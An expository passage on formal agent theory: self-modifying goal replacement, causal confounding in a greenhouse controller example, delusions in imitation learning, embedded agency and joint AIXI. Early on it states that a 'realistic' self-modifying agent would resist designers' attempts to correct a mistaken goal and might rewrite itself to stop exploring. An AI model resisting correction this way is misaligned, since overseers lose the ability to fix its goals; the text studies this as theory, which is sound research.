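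| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 5.3 |

The hedonistic controller replaces its goal because the new one always gives it the maximum score. The ignorant controller is indifferent to the change, so it might make it by accident. The realistic controller expects 0.8 today and then 0.5 a day with the roof closed, a discounted total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.3, and keeps its goal.

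Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally if neither the environment nor the goals depend on the names themselves. Adopting a goal that everything satisfies is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whichever policy it names. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses the best actions as judged by the original goal.

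The proof for realistic agents is by contradiction. If the agent named a policy that would act badly after some observation, it would lower the expected total, because every observation has positive probability in this model. An optimal agent would therefore not name that policy. The argument covers only histories that the agent actually reaches, so a later policy may still contain terrible rules for histories that should never occur.

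A realistic agent can still be unsafe. If its designers made a mistake in its original goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected total utility.

### One larger policy

The name of the next policy is part of the action, so the history records it. Let p_t be the name in the action a_{t-1}, and π_{p_t} the policy it refers to. We can then define

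D_t(a | h_t) = π_{p_t}(a | h_t),

with the agent's initial policy in place of π_{p_t} at the first decision. This is a single function on all histories. At every step it gives the same action probabilities as whichever policy the agent is using, so it produces the same trajectory distribution. The controller that rewrites itself therefore follows one fixed policy, and rewriting is one of the actions that this policy can choose.

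The construction also works when someone else makes the changes, as long as the history determines them. If an engineer installs a new program after the third wrong forecast, the history shows which program is in use, and D applies that program's rule.

Suppose instead that the engineer privately tosses a coin to decide whether to install the new program, and leaves no record. The history no longer determines which program is running, but D can be the average of the programs' rules, with each program weighted by its probability given the history. The jeweller's mixed strategy became a behaviour strategy in the same way. Averaging works here because the engineer's coin affects only the controller.

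### A hidden coin

Now suppose a fault in the wiring acts like a fair coin that nobody can see. On heads, a surge puts out a lamp and corrupts the controller's program so that the controller opens the roof. On tails, the roof stays closed and the lamp stays on. The roof has no effect on the lamp. The controller acts first and then observes the lamp, so the two possible runs are (open, off) and (closed, on), each with probability 1/2.

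The chain rule of probability splits this distribution into two factors:

P(a, o) = P(a) · P(o | a).

The first factor looks like a policy that opens the roof half the time, and the second looks like an environment in which the observation copies the action, so the lamp goes out whenever the roof opens. Together they give both runs the right probabilities. If the same thing happened every night, with a new toss and a working lamp each time, no record of the greenhouse would contradict that policy and environment.

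But if a worker opens the roof by hand, whichever way the coin has fallen, the lamp goes out only half the time. Writing do(a) for an action that someone sets from outside, we have

P(off | open) = 1, but P(off | do(open)) = 1/2.

If an owner trusted the split and bolted the roof shut, expecting the lamp to stay on every night, the lamp would still go out on half the nights.

In a second greenhouse, opening the roof does cut the power to the lamp, and the controller tosses its own coin to decide whether to open it. The trajectory distribution is the same as in the first, so we can't tell the two greenhouses apart by watching, but we can by opening the roof by hand a few times. When we recovered an environment's probabilities from the trajectory distribution by division, we assumed that the environment was like the second greenhouse.

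### The independence condition

Let x stand for the hidden facts about the environment. The probability of the next observation after an action is

P(o | h, a) = Σ_x P(x | h, a) · p(o | h, a, x),

while its probability after someone sets the action from outside is

P(o | h, do(a)) = Σ_x P(x | h) · p(o | h, a, x).

The sums differ only in their weights. An action that the agent chose may be evidence about x, but an action that someone else imposed at random is not. The sums are equal if, at every decision, the action is independent of hidden facts about the environment given the history, that is, if P(x | h, a) = P(x | h), or equivalently P(a | h, x) = P(a | h). This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the sums could also agree by coincidence, or because x makes no difference to what the agent observes.

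A hidden fact doesn't by itself violate the condition. The hospital porter can't see which side the ward is on, but that fact influences his turn only through the signs, which are in his history. In the first greenhouse, the coin influences the action, but the history contains no information about the coin. If a warning light showed the surge before the controller acted, the condition would hold again.

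An environment could also tamper with the agent's memory, so that the agent no longer acts on its true history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes work by Orseau and Ring on agents whose memories the environment can modify. Such tampering breaks the condition if its cause also affects the agent's later observations.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe the same failure in programs that learn to act by imitating recorded behaviour. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. In the expert's records, each box is opened half the time, and the opened box always contains the prize. A program that learns to imitate the expert from these records, without knowing where the prize is, picks a box at random, predicts a prize with certainty, and gets a frog half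 the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a "delusion", because the program treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which only the expert knew.

They correct it by changing how the program updates its beliefs. Let θ be the box with the prize. After action a and observation o, the deluded program gives θ a probability proportional to

P(θ) · P(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would have chosen a. It belongs in the formula when the expert acts, but the program should leave it out after its own actions, so that the program learns from the effects of an action but not from having chosen it. If the program draws a possible θ from these corrected beliefs and does what the expert would do if that θ were true, it is using Thompson sampling, the gambler's method.

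Choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the program would correctly predict a prize every time, even though the expert's records would be the same.

### Agents inside their environments

The greenhouse example involves a wiring fault, but every physical agent is exposed to its surroundings to some extent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence.

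Agents like Emmy differ from Alexei in four related ways. They have no well-defined channels for observations and actions. They are smaller than their environment, so they can't hold a complete model of it. They can reason about and improve themselves. And they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The first difference matters most for defining a policy, because without a clear list of observations and actions, a decision rule has no definite history to take as input.

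An agent that knows its own program can have trouble with even a trivial choice. Suppose it can take five dollars or ten, and knows its program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To work out what would happen if it took the five, it would have to divide by the probability of taking the five, which is zero. An observer gets the same undefined ratio, 0/0, when trying to infer a policy's rule for a history that never occurs, but the agent needs the answer in order to choose.

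Logic doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it proves that taking five is worth more than taking ten, it takes five, and otherwise it takes ten. One statement it might try to prove is "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get nothing".

1. If the statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take five.
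2. The statement would then be true. The agent would get five, and the part about taking ten would hold because a conditional with a false premise counts as true.
3. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement for which one can prove this has a proof.

An agent that searches for long enough will therefore find the proof and take the five dollars.

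The problem looks easy from outside, where an observer can compare an agent that takes five dollars with one that takes ten. Demski and Garrabrant reply that imagining different agents in the same situation already requires dividing the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. They accept that whoever describes the problem may partly invent the division. Still, people manage to take the ten dollars, and nobody can fully explain how.

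### Predicting actions and observations together

If the line between agent and environment is hard to draw, one could try to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations without drawing it. AIXI considers programs that take its actions as input and return observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define a variant, "joint AIXI", which considers programs that produce both the actions and the observations. When joint AIXI acts, the programs that predicted its action gain weight, so its own choices count as evidence about the world.

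This can prevent it from learning a very simple pattern. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which every observation copies the latest action. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of the next observation. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct observations falls to zero, whereas the probability assigned by AIXI's predictor stays above a fixed positive number.

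No program can produce these sequences of actions, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the theorem doesn't show that it would fail in practice. The failure also depends on the predictor's probabilities adding up to less than one, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

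Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents with beliefs about "universes", which are probability distributions over whole histories of both the agent's actions and its observations. The chain rule still splits every universe into a policy and an environment, but these agents differ in that their beliefs about the two parts may be linked.

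For example, suppose the baker and the cheesemaker each leave a single exchange to a program from the same supplier. The baker's program assigns equal probability to both programs being friendly, in which case each cooperates with probability 0.9, and to both being hostile, in which case each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the baker's program cooperates, the probability that both are friendly rises to 0.9, so the other program cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the probability that the other cooperates is only 0.18. With the payoffs from the bakery, the expected payoff is 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 from cooperating and 5 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.82 = 1.72 from defecting, so the baker's program cooperates.

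If the agent thought the two types were independent, it would expect the other program to cooperate with probability 1/2 whatever the agent did, so its expected payoff would be 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by how much information the policy carries about the environment, which is one bit in the first case and zero in the second. They prove that when the initial beliefs about policy and environment are independent, their agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that treats the environment as separate.

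Their agents deliberately use P(o | h, a) and not P(o | h, do(a)). In the bakery, this choice leads to cooperation, and whether it is rational is the same question disputed in Newcomb's problem. In the first greenhouse, it would lead a repaired controller, now free to choose, to keep the roof closed so that the lamp stays on. The lamp would still go out on half of the nights, and the controller could learn from this that closing the roof doesn't help.

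Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's beliefs give positive weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the true probabilities along the run that occurs. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent's own policy. The baker's program doesn't meet it, because it cooperates with certainty and neither of the types it considers does. To meet the condition in general, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can consistently predict universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They also prove that if simpler universes get more weight, beliefs about policy and environment are always linked, because two agents that share a program take less code to describe than two that don't.

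Even an accurate model of the run can leave out most of the environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state by a fair coin toss, another holds it fixed, and after each action the agent receives an unreliable reading of the state. An agent that could hold the state for any number of steps could form infinitely many different beliefs from its readings. One controller in the example, with three memory states, never holds the state more than twice in a row. It gets at most three readings between resets, so a finite model predicts everything that happens while it is in charge. That model would not predict the readings of a controller that held the state for longer.

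### When the separation is a good approximation

The separation of agent and environment is exact for a given record if the agent's choices depend only on the record and private randomness, and the environment responds only to the recorded actions, not to the program that chose them. Engineers often meet both conditions by shielding a controller from everything except its sensors. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers leave the controller out of their probability models and treat each action as an input, which gives the correct beliefs. They add that delusions have little effect when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts. Wyeth and Hutter argue, more practically, that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to model the environment separately.

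When the independence condition fails only slightly, the error may be small. Suppose the greenhouse fault strikes on one night in a hundred. On all other nights the controller tosses its own coin, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever it does. Then

P(off | open) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505,

compared with a true effect of 0.5. In general, the error is at most half the sum, over all x, of the absolute differences between P(x | h, a) and P(x | h).

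A rare fault can still cause a large error if the action is also rare. If a working controller opens the roof on only one night in a thousand, the fault causes most of the openings, and P(off | open) rises to about 0.92. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects disaster on the right, and this could become its reason for always going left.

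Deliberate experiments reduce this kind of error. If the controller opened the roof on 5 per cent of nights, using a source of randomness that the fault can't affect, P(off | open) would fall to about 0.55. But random trials can mislead when others respond to the agent's program. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose employer can read his program before hiring him. Stealing once on an unpredictable random impulse might not harm the guard's prospects, but the employer wouldn't hire him if his policy were to steal.
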